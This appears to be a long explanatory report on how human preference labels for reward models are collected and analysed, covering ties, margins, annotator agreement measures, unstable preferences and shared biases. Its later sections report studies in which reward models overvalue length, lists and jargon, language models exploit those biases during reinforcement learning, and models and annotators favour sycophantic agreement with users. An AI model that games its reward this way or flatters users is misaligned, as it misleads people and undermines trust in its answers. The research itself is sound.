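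It is unclear which way of handling ties works best for reward models. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* found that Davidson's model fitted results from algorithms significantly worse than simpler ways of handling them. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) found that modelling ties improved preference learning, but had no human dataset that recorded ties. Developers add to this shortage when they encourage ties and then delete them, as OpenAI did.

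### Using the strength of a preference

When annotators also record how much better one response is, the standard loss doesn't use that information. A **margin** is one way to include it. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a number from the score difference before applying σ, and used a larger number for stronger preferences. In Lambert's example, responses rated 5 and 2 have a margin of 3. If D and A had those ratings, their score difference of 3 would become 0, and the loss for that comparison would rise from 0.049 to 0.693. Training would therefore keep increasing the difference between their scores. Lambert reports that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing smaller improvements from it at larger scale.

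The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes another method, soft labels. The developer might record D over C as 0.8 of a win for D and 0.2 for C, instead of as a certain win for D. The loss is then lowest at a score difference of 1.39, where the Bradley-Terry probability that D wins is 0.8. Unlike a plain comparison, a soft label sets how far apart the scores should be. But someone has to decide that "slightly better" means 0.8 rather than 0.7, and annotators may use the phrase differently.

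*ResponseRank* (2025) avoids fixed numbers by ranking the comparisons themselves. Suppose there is evidence that D is preferred to A more strongly than to C. The method scores each comparison by the difference between its two responses' scores, here 3 and 1, and adds an artificial item with a score of 0. It then applies the Plackett-Luce model to the order "D over A, D over C, artificial item", which has a probability of 0.62 with these scores. A comparison with no information about strength is ranked only against the artificial item, which gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Developers can therefore mix comparisons that have strength information with ones that don't.

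### What one score can't represent

The Bradley-Terry model constrains the strength of preferences as well as their order. If annotators prefer D to C 73% of the time and C to A 88% of the time, the score differences must be 1 and 2. The difference between D and A must then be 3, so annotators should prefer D to A 95% of the time. If they do so only 85% of the time, no set of scores fits all three figures, even though the order D, C, A is consistent.

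*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) states the general condition for a single score per response to reproduce the preference probabilities. Each probability implies a score difference between two responses, and these differences must add up to zero around any loop of three responses, such as from D to C to A and back to D.

A cycle is the most obvious violation of this condition. Explanations E, F and G from the earlier section form one, with each beating the next by two annotators to one. Each win implies a score difference of 0.69, so the differences around the loop add up to 2.08 instead of 0. The best fit for a Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

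Developers sometimes remove cycles before using the data. Yang and colleagues did this when building a benchmark from about 94,000 judgements of answers about videos. They merged the annotators' preferences into a network of 57,998 links, then deleted about 22% of the links, leaving 45,036 and no cycles. This produced a consistent ranking for each question, but the deleted links may include real differences of opinion as well as mistakes.

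The alternative is to give each response several numbers. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* describes the General Preference Model, which represents each response as a vector and compares two vectors with a rule whose result changes sign when they swap places. For example, if E, F and G are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1 and the comparison is the sine of the angle from one to the next, then E beats F, F beats G and G beats E, each with a probability of about 70%. Such a model doesn't provide the single reward that standard reinforcement learning uses. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead compares each new response with others in a group, separately on each dimension.

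One score also can't represent two groups with opposite preferences. Suppose half the annotators are parents who want something short to read aloud and rank three of the previous section's responses J > M > L. The other half are science teachers who want exact terms and rank them L > M > J. The annotators then split evenly on every pair, so the reward model learns to give all three responses the same score. It would learn the same thing from annotators who had no preference and chose at random.

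If one group is larger, the response it prefers scores higher. With 60% parents, J scores about 0.27 higher than M. This difference is small, but reinforcement learning favours higher-scoring responses, so the language model may learn to write like J for nearly everyone.

The Plackett-Luce model doesn't solve this problem, because it also uses one score per response. When the two groups are the same size, the best fit gives M a score about 0.35 higher than J and L. The model then assigns a probability of 21% to each of the two orders that start with M, which no annotator gave, and 17% to each of the two orders that annotators did give. The two groups are visible in the complete rankings. But once developers split the rankings into pairs and discard the record of which pairs came from the same annotator, the data look exactly as they would if the annotators had no preference.

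## Agreement between annotators and consistency within one annotator

Annotators with firm but opposite views can produce the same comparison data as annotators who guess. A developer can tell these cases apart by measuring how often several people agree about the same responses and how often one person gives the same answer when asked again later.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the **agreement rate**, the share of comparisons on which two annotators choose the same response. For example, two annotators rank the four moon landing explanations: J (plain and accurate), K (plain but false), L (accurate but too technical) and M (plain but long). One ranks them J > M > L > K. The other, who puts helpfulness above truthfulness, ranks them J > M > K > L. They agree on five of the six possible pairs, all except L and K, so their agreement rate is 5/6, or 83%.

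Two people who guessed would agree on about half the pairs. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement rate − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is (0.83 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.67. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

**Krippendorff's alpha** uses disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

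The annotators disagree on one pair in six and would disagree on one in two by chance, so alpha is also 0.67, apart from a small correction for sample size. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators who judge the same items, while alpha also allows for more annotators, missing judgements and ordered scales, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains. Klaus Krippendorff suggested 0.667 as a threshold for reliable data, and *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) uses it to separate questions people agree on from those they don't.

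**Kendall's tau** compares two whole rankings. It is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67 again. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

The measures match in this example because there are no ties and chance agreement is 50%. The agreement rate becomes misleading when one label is much more common than the others. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), AI judges labelled whether source documents supported each answer, and pairs of judges gave the same label 84.3% of the time on average. But 86% of the answers counted as fully supported, and judges who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on about three quarters of the answers. The same problem affects yes-or-no fields for rare faults, such as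 violent content. It matters less for comparisons if each response is equally likely to appear on the left or the right.

### Agreement on ranked responses

OpenAI's projects provide the best-known figures. Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement among the annotators who ranked InstructGPT's training data, and among a new group who had not taken a screening test. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had annotators and researchers choose between two summaries of a Reddit post. Ziegler and colleagues had annotators and researchers choose the best of four texts, either summaries or story continuations meant to sound positive. The last column of the table shows the published rates corrected for chance, taken as 50% for two options and 25% for four.

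| Who judged | Choice | Agreement rate | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training annotators | One of two | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| New, unscreened InstructGPT annotators | One of two | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Researchers, summaries (2020) | One of two | 73% | 0.46 |
| Annotators, summaries (2020) | One of two | 72% | 0.44 |
| Researchers, summaries (2019) | Best of four | 61% | 0.48 |
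| Researchers, positive stories (2019) | Best of four | 62% | 0.49 |
| Annotators, summaries (2019) | Best of four | 46% | 0.28 |
| Annotators, positive stories (2019) | Best of four | 38% | 0.17 |

After the correction, the researchers' rate of about 60% on four options is almost equivalent to 73% on two. The annotators hired in 2019 did much worse than the researchers. For the 2020 project, OpenAI gave annotators detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room for questions, and these annotators agreed with each other about as often as the researchers did. The training probably helped, but the task format also changed.

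Surprisingly, the unscreened annotators agreed more often than the screened ones. Ouyang and colleagues screened for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful text, which don't necessarily make people agree more. The two groups may also have judged different responses, and annotators agree more often when one response is clearly better.

More recent figures vary just as widely. *TaP* (2025) reports that human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 preference samples. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 people online to judge 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with three people per pair. These annotators had an alpha of only 0.25, which corresponds to about 63% agreement, and they matched the original annotator's choice 59% of the time.

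Krippendorff's alpha threshold of 0.667 corresponds to about 83% agreement when annotators choose between two responses, and none of these groups reached it. Jin and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.701, but they used explicit criteria and removed disputed samples. The threshold is probably too strict for reward models. It makes sense when each individual label has to be right, but a reward model learns from many thousands of labels, so random errors partly cancel out.

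### What an agreement rate of 73% means

An agreement rate of 73% doesn't mean that annotators are right 73% of the time. Suppose that one response in each pair really is better and that each annotator independently picks it with probability p. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

The solution is p ≈ 0.84, so each annotator would be wrong on about one comparison in six. The agreement rate is lower than 84% because either annotator's mistake can cause a disagreement.

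This calculation wrongly assumes that every pair is equally difficult. Stiennon and colleagues report that researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, which were between a person's summary and one from a weaker model.

In an extreme case, 46% of the pairs could be so obvious that everyone chooses correctly, and the other 54% so close that everyone guesses. Annotators would agree on all the obvious pairs and half the close ones, which again gives 73% agreement. But their average chance of picking the better response would be 73%, not 84%. If annotators do at least as well as guessing on every pair and make their mistakes independently, the average must lie between these two values, so 84% is an upper limit.

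If three people judged each pair and all pairs were equally difficult, the majority would be right about 93% of the time, because it would be wrong only when at least two people made the same mistake. If the pairs were a mixture of obvious ones and pure guesses, the majority would be no more accurate than one person. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common choice of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If all pairs were equally difficult and the researchers were as accurate as the annotators, agreement would have risen to about 78%, whereas with the mixture it would not have risen at all. So most of the disagreement in their data probably didn't come from pairs on which people were guessing.

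On some pairs it isn't clear that either response is better. Stiennon and colleagues describe two summaries of a post by someone who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without a mother. One summary mentions doubts about trying on dresses, which the poster never quite expressed, and doubts about the bridal party. The other is accurate but mentions only the fear of crying and offending the future mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the summary that covered more and three chose the accurate one, and neither choice seems wrong.

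Annotators can also make the same mistake, in which case they agree and no measure of agreement reveals the problem.

### How well a reward model predicts new annotators

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a reward model learns what people generally prefer or only the tastes of the annotators whose rankings trained it. They divided their annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on the rankings of four groups and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been left out once. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators whose rankings they were trained on and 69.6% of those made by the annotators left out.

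The 2.8-point drop is small, so most of what the models learned applied to the other annotators too. But all five groups had passed the same screening test and worked for the same researchers under the same instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about people with different backgrounds or instructions.

A reward model that predicts 72.4% of an annotator's choices does about as well as another annotator would, since the annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. How close this is to the best possible accuracy depends on why the annotators disagree. If annotators are right 84% of the time on every pair, a perfect reward model would match 84% of their choices, and one that matches 72.4% is right on only about 83% of pairs. If the disagreements all come from guesses on close pairs, no model could do much better than 73%, and this one is already close to that limit.

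### One annotator asked twice

*Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) treats high agreement among its four annotators as a sign that their preferences are stable. This is reasonable, because people who choose at random can't agree very often. Low agreement is harder to interpret, because the annotators may have stable but different views, or each may change their mind from day to day. Asking the same people to judge the same items again can distinguish these cases.

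In October 2026, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reported such a test. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One response in each pair used personal information about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten of the participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%).

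| First judgement | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |

These participants were judging answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what a stranger wanted. Even so, they failed to repeat about a third of their preferences. Some of these changes were to "about the same" rather than to the opposite preference. Some participants may have had good reasons to change their minds, such as no longer needing the information.

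With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could be from about 57% to 78%, and the range is probably wider because the comparisons came from just ten people. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. It is plausible, though, because the Bradley-Terry model also predicts that choices become less predictable as two responses get closer in quality. The researchers used only the "much better" comparisons to test their reward model. This gives a cleaner test but leaves out the close comparisons, which are the hardest to predict.

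Other judgements are much more stable. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the original. Yet alpha between annotators was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. Each annotator seems to have had a fairly steady idea of what "similar in meaning" meant, but these ideas differed between annotators. Agreement within one point is a lenient test on a five-point scale, however, and similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference.

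People may not notice when someone changes their answer. In studies of **choice blindness**, researchers secretly swap a person's choice for the alternative and see whether the person objects. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) did this with preference data and found that annotators did not detect the swaps. An annotator's later explanation is therefore weak evidence that the choice was carefully considered. The paper also found that reward models trained on such unstable labels showed no visible change in the usual evaluation metrics.

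### Whether every label records a preference

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels don't record a preference. They start from research on opinion surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and researchers call such answers **non-attitudes**.

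In other cases, people form a preference only when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. This is a **constructed preference**. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers should check whether labels are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and are mainly concerned about judgements of values, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral.

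#### The evidence from repeated scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in two public datasets where one person had scored nearly the same thing more than once. People scored responses from language models in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms, both on scales of about 100 points. The researchers counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By that measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

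They also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which seems hard to reconcile with the 20%. The 56% is close to the 55% they found in a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs. That pool probably includes different responses to similar prompts, and different responses can deserve different scores, so the 20% is the safer estimate.

A stricter test included only cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were identical. This left 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM, with an average difference of 35 points. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" three times, and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

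The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors in carrying out the task and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They classified the greeting as a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain such different scores. They classified the answer about West as a constructed preference because a reader could find it either balanced or evasive.

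These percentages can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. Their classification also depended partly on whether they could imagine a reason for a preference, so it's not surprising that they classified all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes. The researchers acknowledge that the classifications are interpretations and that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can look the same.

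The PRISM data are also scores, not rankings. An annotator might give the greeting 10 on one day and 100 on another, yet always prefer it to a reply that ignores the user. Ziegler and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in an early version of their project, where scores from 1 to 10 drifted as annotators got used to better or worse texts. Comparisons avoid this drift, so they may be considerably more stable than PRISM's scores.

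In PluriHarms, three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the annotators' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average also fell from 80 to 65 with the new wording, so the effect was not just random. For two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% of paired scores differed by that much.

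Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower. Leaving out the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This is their strongest evidence that inconsistency matters, but their measure of inconsistency is questionable. It depends on how much an annotator's scores vary among different prompts on the same theme, and a careful annotator's scores should vary because some of those prompts are more harmful than others. An annotator who gives nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent and will also have a high average. The researchers adjust for how each person uses the scale, but this may not remove the effect completely.

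#### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection that better statistical models could handle the inconsistency, for instance by estimating each annotator's reliability. They reply that absent preferences, constructed preferences and unclear questions need different treatment, and that a standard noise model doesn't account for errors that lean in one direction, as they did with harm scores. A model could in principle learn that some labels carry no information, but it would need repeated judgements, which most preference datasets lack.

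Ghafouri and colleagues also respond to the objection that the present method works well enough because errors average out over many labels. They reply that averaging removes only random errors, not those that follow the wording of a prompt. This is right, but it also limits their argument. If annotators have no preference between two greetings and choose at random, a reward model will correctly learn to give the greetings similar scores. These labels waste money but do little damage. Labels do damage when annotators without a preference all choose by the same irrelevant feature, such as length. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train reward models on filtered data, and they say they don't yet know whether filtering would improve the models.

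Inattention is a simpler explanation for the inconsistencies, but it is unlikely to explain all of them. The researchers reply that the inconsistencies depend on the content and wording, and persist among people who pass attention checks. Someone who passes a check can still be careless a minute later, though, and for the greeting, a careless click seems at least as likely as a missing preference.

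They concede more to the objection about cost, agreeing that testing every label would be too expensive, but they suggest that a small set of repeated items could be useful. The number of repeats needed depends on the purpose. The 75 repeats in the October test leave an uncertainty of about 11 points in either direction, and reducing it to 3 points would take more than 900 repeats.

The last two objections are that human preferences may become less important as developers use more rewards that a program can check, and that non-attitudes may be too rare to affect real models. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the first possible, but point out that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still depend on human judgement. They reply to the second that the effects appear in widely used datasets, but agree that nobody yet knows how common non-attitudes are. That seems fair, since they have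 shown that some labels are nearly meaningless, but not that such labels make up a large share of comparisons between responses.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

A disagreement can come from a careless error, an ambiguous criterion, a real difference in values or the lack of any preference. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on annotator disagreement, points out that sources of disagreement can interact, for example when people from different groups interpret the same ambiguous text differently. Separating them is still useful, because a remedy for one can be useless or harmful for another.

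| Cause | Moon landing example | If the same person judges again | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error | An annotator overlooks the false claim in K and prefers it to M | The choice often changes | More labels per pair, or discussion |
| Ambiguous criterion | One annotator reads "a few sentences" as a strict limit and another doesn't, so they disagree about J and M | The choice usually stays the same | Clearer instructions |
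| Difference in values | A parent prefers J and a science teacher prefers L | The choice usually stays the same | Keep both choices in the data |
| No preference | The responses are "Explain gravity" and "Explain war" | The choice changes at random | Allow a tie |

Stiennon and colleagues found that removing the annotators who disagreed most with the others, an obvious remedy for carelessness, didn't improve their reward model. Leaving out labels that annotators had marked with low confidence made the model worse. Even a fairly unreliable label contains some information, so getting a second annotator's label can be more useful than deleting the first.

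Carelessness may also explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text on the screen so that annotators had to move the mouse over words to read them. Annotators who disagreed read almost the same share of the words as those who agreed (57% and 58%), but they read slightly more slowly and went back and forth between the two responses more often. This looks more like hesitation over a hard choice than haste. But the differences were small, and the method may have made people read more carefully than usual.

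Annotators who interpret a criterion differently can each answer repeated questions consistently, so repeating questions doesn't reveal that the criterion is ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. To detect this, researchers need to ask annotators how they understood the criterion. If their interpretations differ, adding more annotators will only give a more precise average of answers to different questions.

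Unlike errors, differences in values should be preserved in the data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined pairs of responses on which annotators disagreed and found causes such as the format of the response, personal taste, the kind of user the response suited, and whether and how the model should refuse a request. These differences are mostly reasonable, but a majority vote hides them, and some developers delete them. For example, the original public release of the HelpSteer2 dataset excluded samples with high disagreement.

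A developer can keep every annotator's choice. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this with soft labels based on several judgements of each pair. If six of ten people prefer response J to response L, for example, the label counts as 0.6 of a win for J. *Rethinking Ground Truth* uses a similar idea for evaluation. Where people agree, it treats the majority's answer as correct, and where they disagree, it tests whether a model can predict how the answers divide. But a soft label doesn't show whether people hold firm but differing views or are all unsure, so the developer also has to record who made each choice and ask some annotators to judge the same pairs again.

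When annotators have no preference, it is best to let them say so. Ghafouri and colleagues note that opinion survey answers change dramatically when people can choose "I don't know". A tie works similarly in a ranking, although it can also mean that the annotator considered both responses carefully and found them equally good. For labels already in the data, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest removing non-attitudes or giving them less weight.

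### Discussing each item

Annotators usually work alone, but they can also discuss a comparison before they decide. Stiennon and colleagues report that researchers agreed on at most about 80% of comparisons without discussion and about 95% with it, so they must have been able to settle many of their disagreements by talking.

In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of edited images by having two experts review five edited versions of a picture together. The experts discussed the faults they saw and agreed on a ranking, with ties allowed. To test this method, the researchers compared the rankings of four experts working alone with those of four pairs. The table shows how often the rankings matched completely.

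| What the experts judged | Working alone | In pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the edit followed the instruction | 90.29% | 93.33% |
| Whether the rest of the picture stayed the same | 82.88% | 95.00% |
| Overall quality | 79.06% | 90.32% |

The improvement was largest for unwanted changes to the rest of the picture. Luo and colleagues explain that these changes are often subtle, so one person can easily miss them and the other can point them out. The same should apply to a false claim in a long response. An annotator who knows that the moon doesn't disappear during the day could correct one who overlooked the mistake in K.

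Some of the improvement would probably have occurred without discussion, because two people's combined judgement is usually less erratic than one person's. Pairs would match more often even if they only averaged their rankings. The study used a different group of experts for each condition. It also doesn't show whether discussion works as well for text.

A high agreement rate after discussion is also harder to interpret than one from people who worked alone, since one annotator may give in to a more confident partner. If a parent and a science teacher have to agree on J or L, the data will show one firm preference and no sign that they disagreed. *Aligning to Illusions* recommends deliberation in which annotators state their criteria before they commit to a choice. If each annotator also records a private choice before the discussion, the developer can see which disagreements ended because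 both people recognised an error and which ended only because the method required a single answer.

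## Errors that annotators share

Discussing a comparison helps correct a mistake only if at least one annotator notices it. If they all make the same mistake, neither discussion nor the agreement rate reveals it.

### Reliable but wrong

A judgement is **reliable** if people give the same answer again, and **valid** if the answer is right, meaning that it reflects the quality the developer wanted to measure. Agreement rates and repeated judgements test only reliability. Suppose two explanations of the moon landing differ in one sentence:

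- N: "The astronauts bounced when they walked, because the moon pulls on you less than the Earth does."
- P: "The astronauts wore heavy boots so they wouldn't float away, because the moon has no gravity."

Suppose response N is true and response P is false. Five annotators who all believe that the moon has no gravity choose P, and choose it again a month later. Their agreement rate and test-retest consistency are both 100%, even though every comparison is wrong.

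Adding annotators can make a shared error worse. If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of choosing the worse response, the majority of three will choose it 65% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 85%. Researchers need evidence from outside the group to find such an error. For example, they can use questions with known answers, or change one feature of a response and see whether people's choices change.

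### Longer responses

A longer response usually covers more, and annotators can see its length at a glance. Checking whether each sentence adds anything takes more effort, so annotators can easily judge thoroughness by length instead.

OpenAI's researchers looked for this effect in 2020. Stiennon and colleagues had people compare summaries from several sources, including the trained model and the original human authors. The trained model's summaries were longer than the human ones, so they estimated how often annotators would have preferred each source at equal length. They fitted a formula to the annotators' choices that amounts to the Bradley-Terry model with an extra term for length:

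P(i beats j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ + β × log(lengthᵢ / lengthⱼ))

Here, s is the general quality of a source and β is the strength of the length effect. If β were 1, a summary 50% longer than an equally good one would win 60% of the time. Setting the length term to zero gives the preference at equal length. With this correction, the trained model's advantage shrank, but annotators still preferred its summaries to the human ones.

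Length has a small effect on ordinary comparisons by people. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how often the rule "pick the longer response" matched people's choices. It matched 55.7% of them in WebGPT, a set of 19,600 comparisons of long answers to questions, where chance would give 50%. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found a consistent but modest tendency to choose longer responses.

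The reward model learned a much stronger preference for length than the annotators had. When Singhal and colleagues trained one on the WebGPT comparisons, its scores for eight responses to the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The model had low confidence on most comparisons, and its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer response. This is probably because length is easy to detect and helps a little in predicting which response people prefer, while the other qualities they care about are harder to learn.

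The problem then became visible during reinforcement learning, when the language model's average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its reward also rose, but only 2% of the increase remained when the researchers compared responses of similar length from before and after training.

### Is a longer response simply better?

Annotators often prefer longer responses because they contain more useful information. The 2020 project also used news articles, for which annotators rated an article's first three sentences at 6.23 out of 7 and the human-written summary at 5.54. The first three sentences were about 50% longer than the summary. The researchers estimated that the three sentences would have scored 5.68 at equal length, so length accounted for roughly four fifths of the gap.

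But the researchers read the 20 cases in which annotators had favoured the three sentences most strongly. In 13 of them the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. The annotators had good reasons for their choices. A statistical correction for length can't distinguish these reasons from bias, because it also removes the value of the content that tends to come with extra words.

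Matched pairs can separate the two. Take J, the short and accurate explanation from the earlier section, and add one of two sentences, each of 12 words:

- Filler: "The moon landing is a story that many people still enjoy today."
- Information: "They needed the suits because the moon has no air to breathe."

Annotators who prefer J with the filler to plain J are rewarding length itself, while those who prefer only the version with added information are rewarding content. Comparing the two longer versions with each other also holds length constant.

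*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs like these, made by having a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, people slightly disfavoured the exaggerated versions (a correlation of −0.12 between having more of the feature and winning), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36).

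*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect of length among lawyers. The researchers had an AI model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and the better document was almost always longer. They later replaced the weaker document in 300 pairs with a new version that was longer than the better one, and twelve practising lawyers judged the pairs again. The better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

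To estimate the role of length, the researchers assumed that being longer helped the better document as much as being shorter hurt it. Under that assumption, length accounts for half of the drop, or 13.3 percentage points. The better document would win 57.0% of the time at equal length, so length would account for about two thirds of its original advantage over 50%. The estimate is rough, since the share not explained by length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

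The researchers warn that the longer versions may contain more useful analysis, so this isn't necessarily bias. The new documents may also have differed from the old ones in other ways. Still, the lawyers now preferred the document meant to be worse slightly more often than not, and that is hard to explain by merit alone unless the extra text improved it considerably. Long legal documents are also slower to check than a few sentences for a child, so length may influence choices about them more.

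### Lists, bold type and emojis

An annotator with several responses to read can find the main points of a list quickly. A list also looks organised even if its content is poor. A parent who wants something about the moon landing to read aloud would probably prefer ordinary sentences, but an annotator may prefer bullet points.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork's preference dataset. When only one of the two responses used a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. They describe these as human choices, although some of the dataset's pairs were built with the help of language models. The comparisons also weren't matched, so the responses with lists may have been better in other ways.

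Their matched pairs provide better evidence. Models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and the reward models differed from the majority of people on only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest figure for any of the five features, so people must have liked the lists too. This is less clearly an error, since a list can make an answer easier to use.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that human evaluators and leading reward models strongly prefer responses with lists, links, bold text and emojis. It also reports that a reward model can learn a significant format bias when less than 1% of its training data is biased. Language models trained on such rewards can easily exploit the bias, because adding bold text is simpler than improving an answer.

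### Confident tone

People often take confidence as a sign of knowledge. An annotator who can't check a claim, or doesn't take the time to, may judge it by how sure the writer sounds.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by giving language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the responses, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for comparison. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, with more missed in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones.

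The annotators even thought that the cautious responses contained more errors than those written without any special instruction, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their judgements aren't a perfect standard, but they put more effort into checking than the annotators did.

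First impressions may explain part of this. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some responses that had been written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though changing the prompt doesn't make a response's claims less true. They seem to have decided first that a response was bad and then found faults that supported that judgment.

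Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show which caused the other, as good responses may also sound more confident. The evidence that training spreads the error is weaker still. Llama 2, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models at the same quality score. But these models differed in many other ways, and the researchers didn't test a reward model. InstructGPT's tendency to hedge suggests that instructions can also make a model less assertive.

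Bharadwaj and colleagues tested jargon, which can also make a response seem expert. Reward models chose the version with jargon more often than people did, and they disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the matched pairs. People may therefore be less impressed by jargon than by a confident tone, though no study here compares the two directly.

### Agreement with the user

**Sycophancy** is telling users what they want to hear when it isn't warranted. Suppose a parent writes, "I told my daughter there's no gravity on the moon. Can you explain the landing to her?" A response based on P confirms the parent's belief, and one based on N corrects it. An annotator may prefer the first response because it seems polite, or because they share the parent's belief.

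Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people prefer responses that match the user's views, using 15,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 label how the two responses in each comparison differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness, then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices with the others held constant. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response won, and truthfulness also helped, but no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

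The researchers then wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they showed crowdworkers a convincing response that agreed with the misconception and a response that explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers, who could not use the internet, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so this experiment is more a test of whether false arguments persuade people than of whether people enjoy agreement.

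Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 had learned some of the same preference. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the response that agreed with the misconception above the one that corrected it with an explanation 45% of the time. Its training data combined human judgements of helpfulness with AI judgements of harmlessness, so the human judgements may not be the only cause.

The most recent measurement, in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes warranted from unwarranted agreement. The preferences came from people, and an AI grader judged how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed more than the other response, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users who compare two models,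 and Community Alignment has annotators from five countries.

| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

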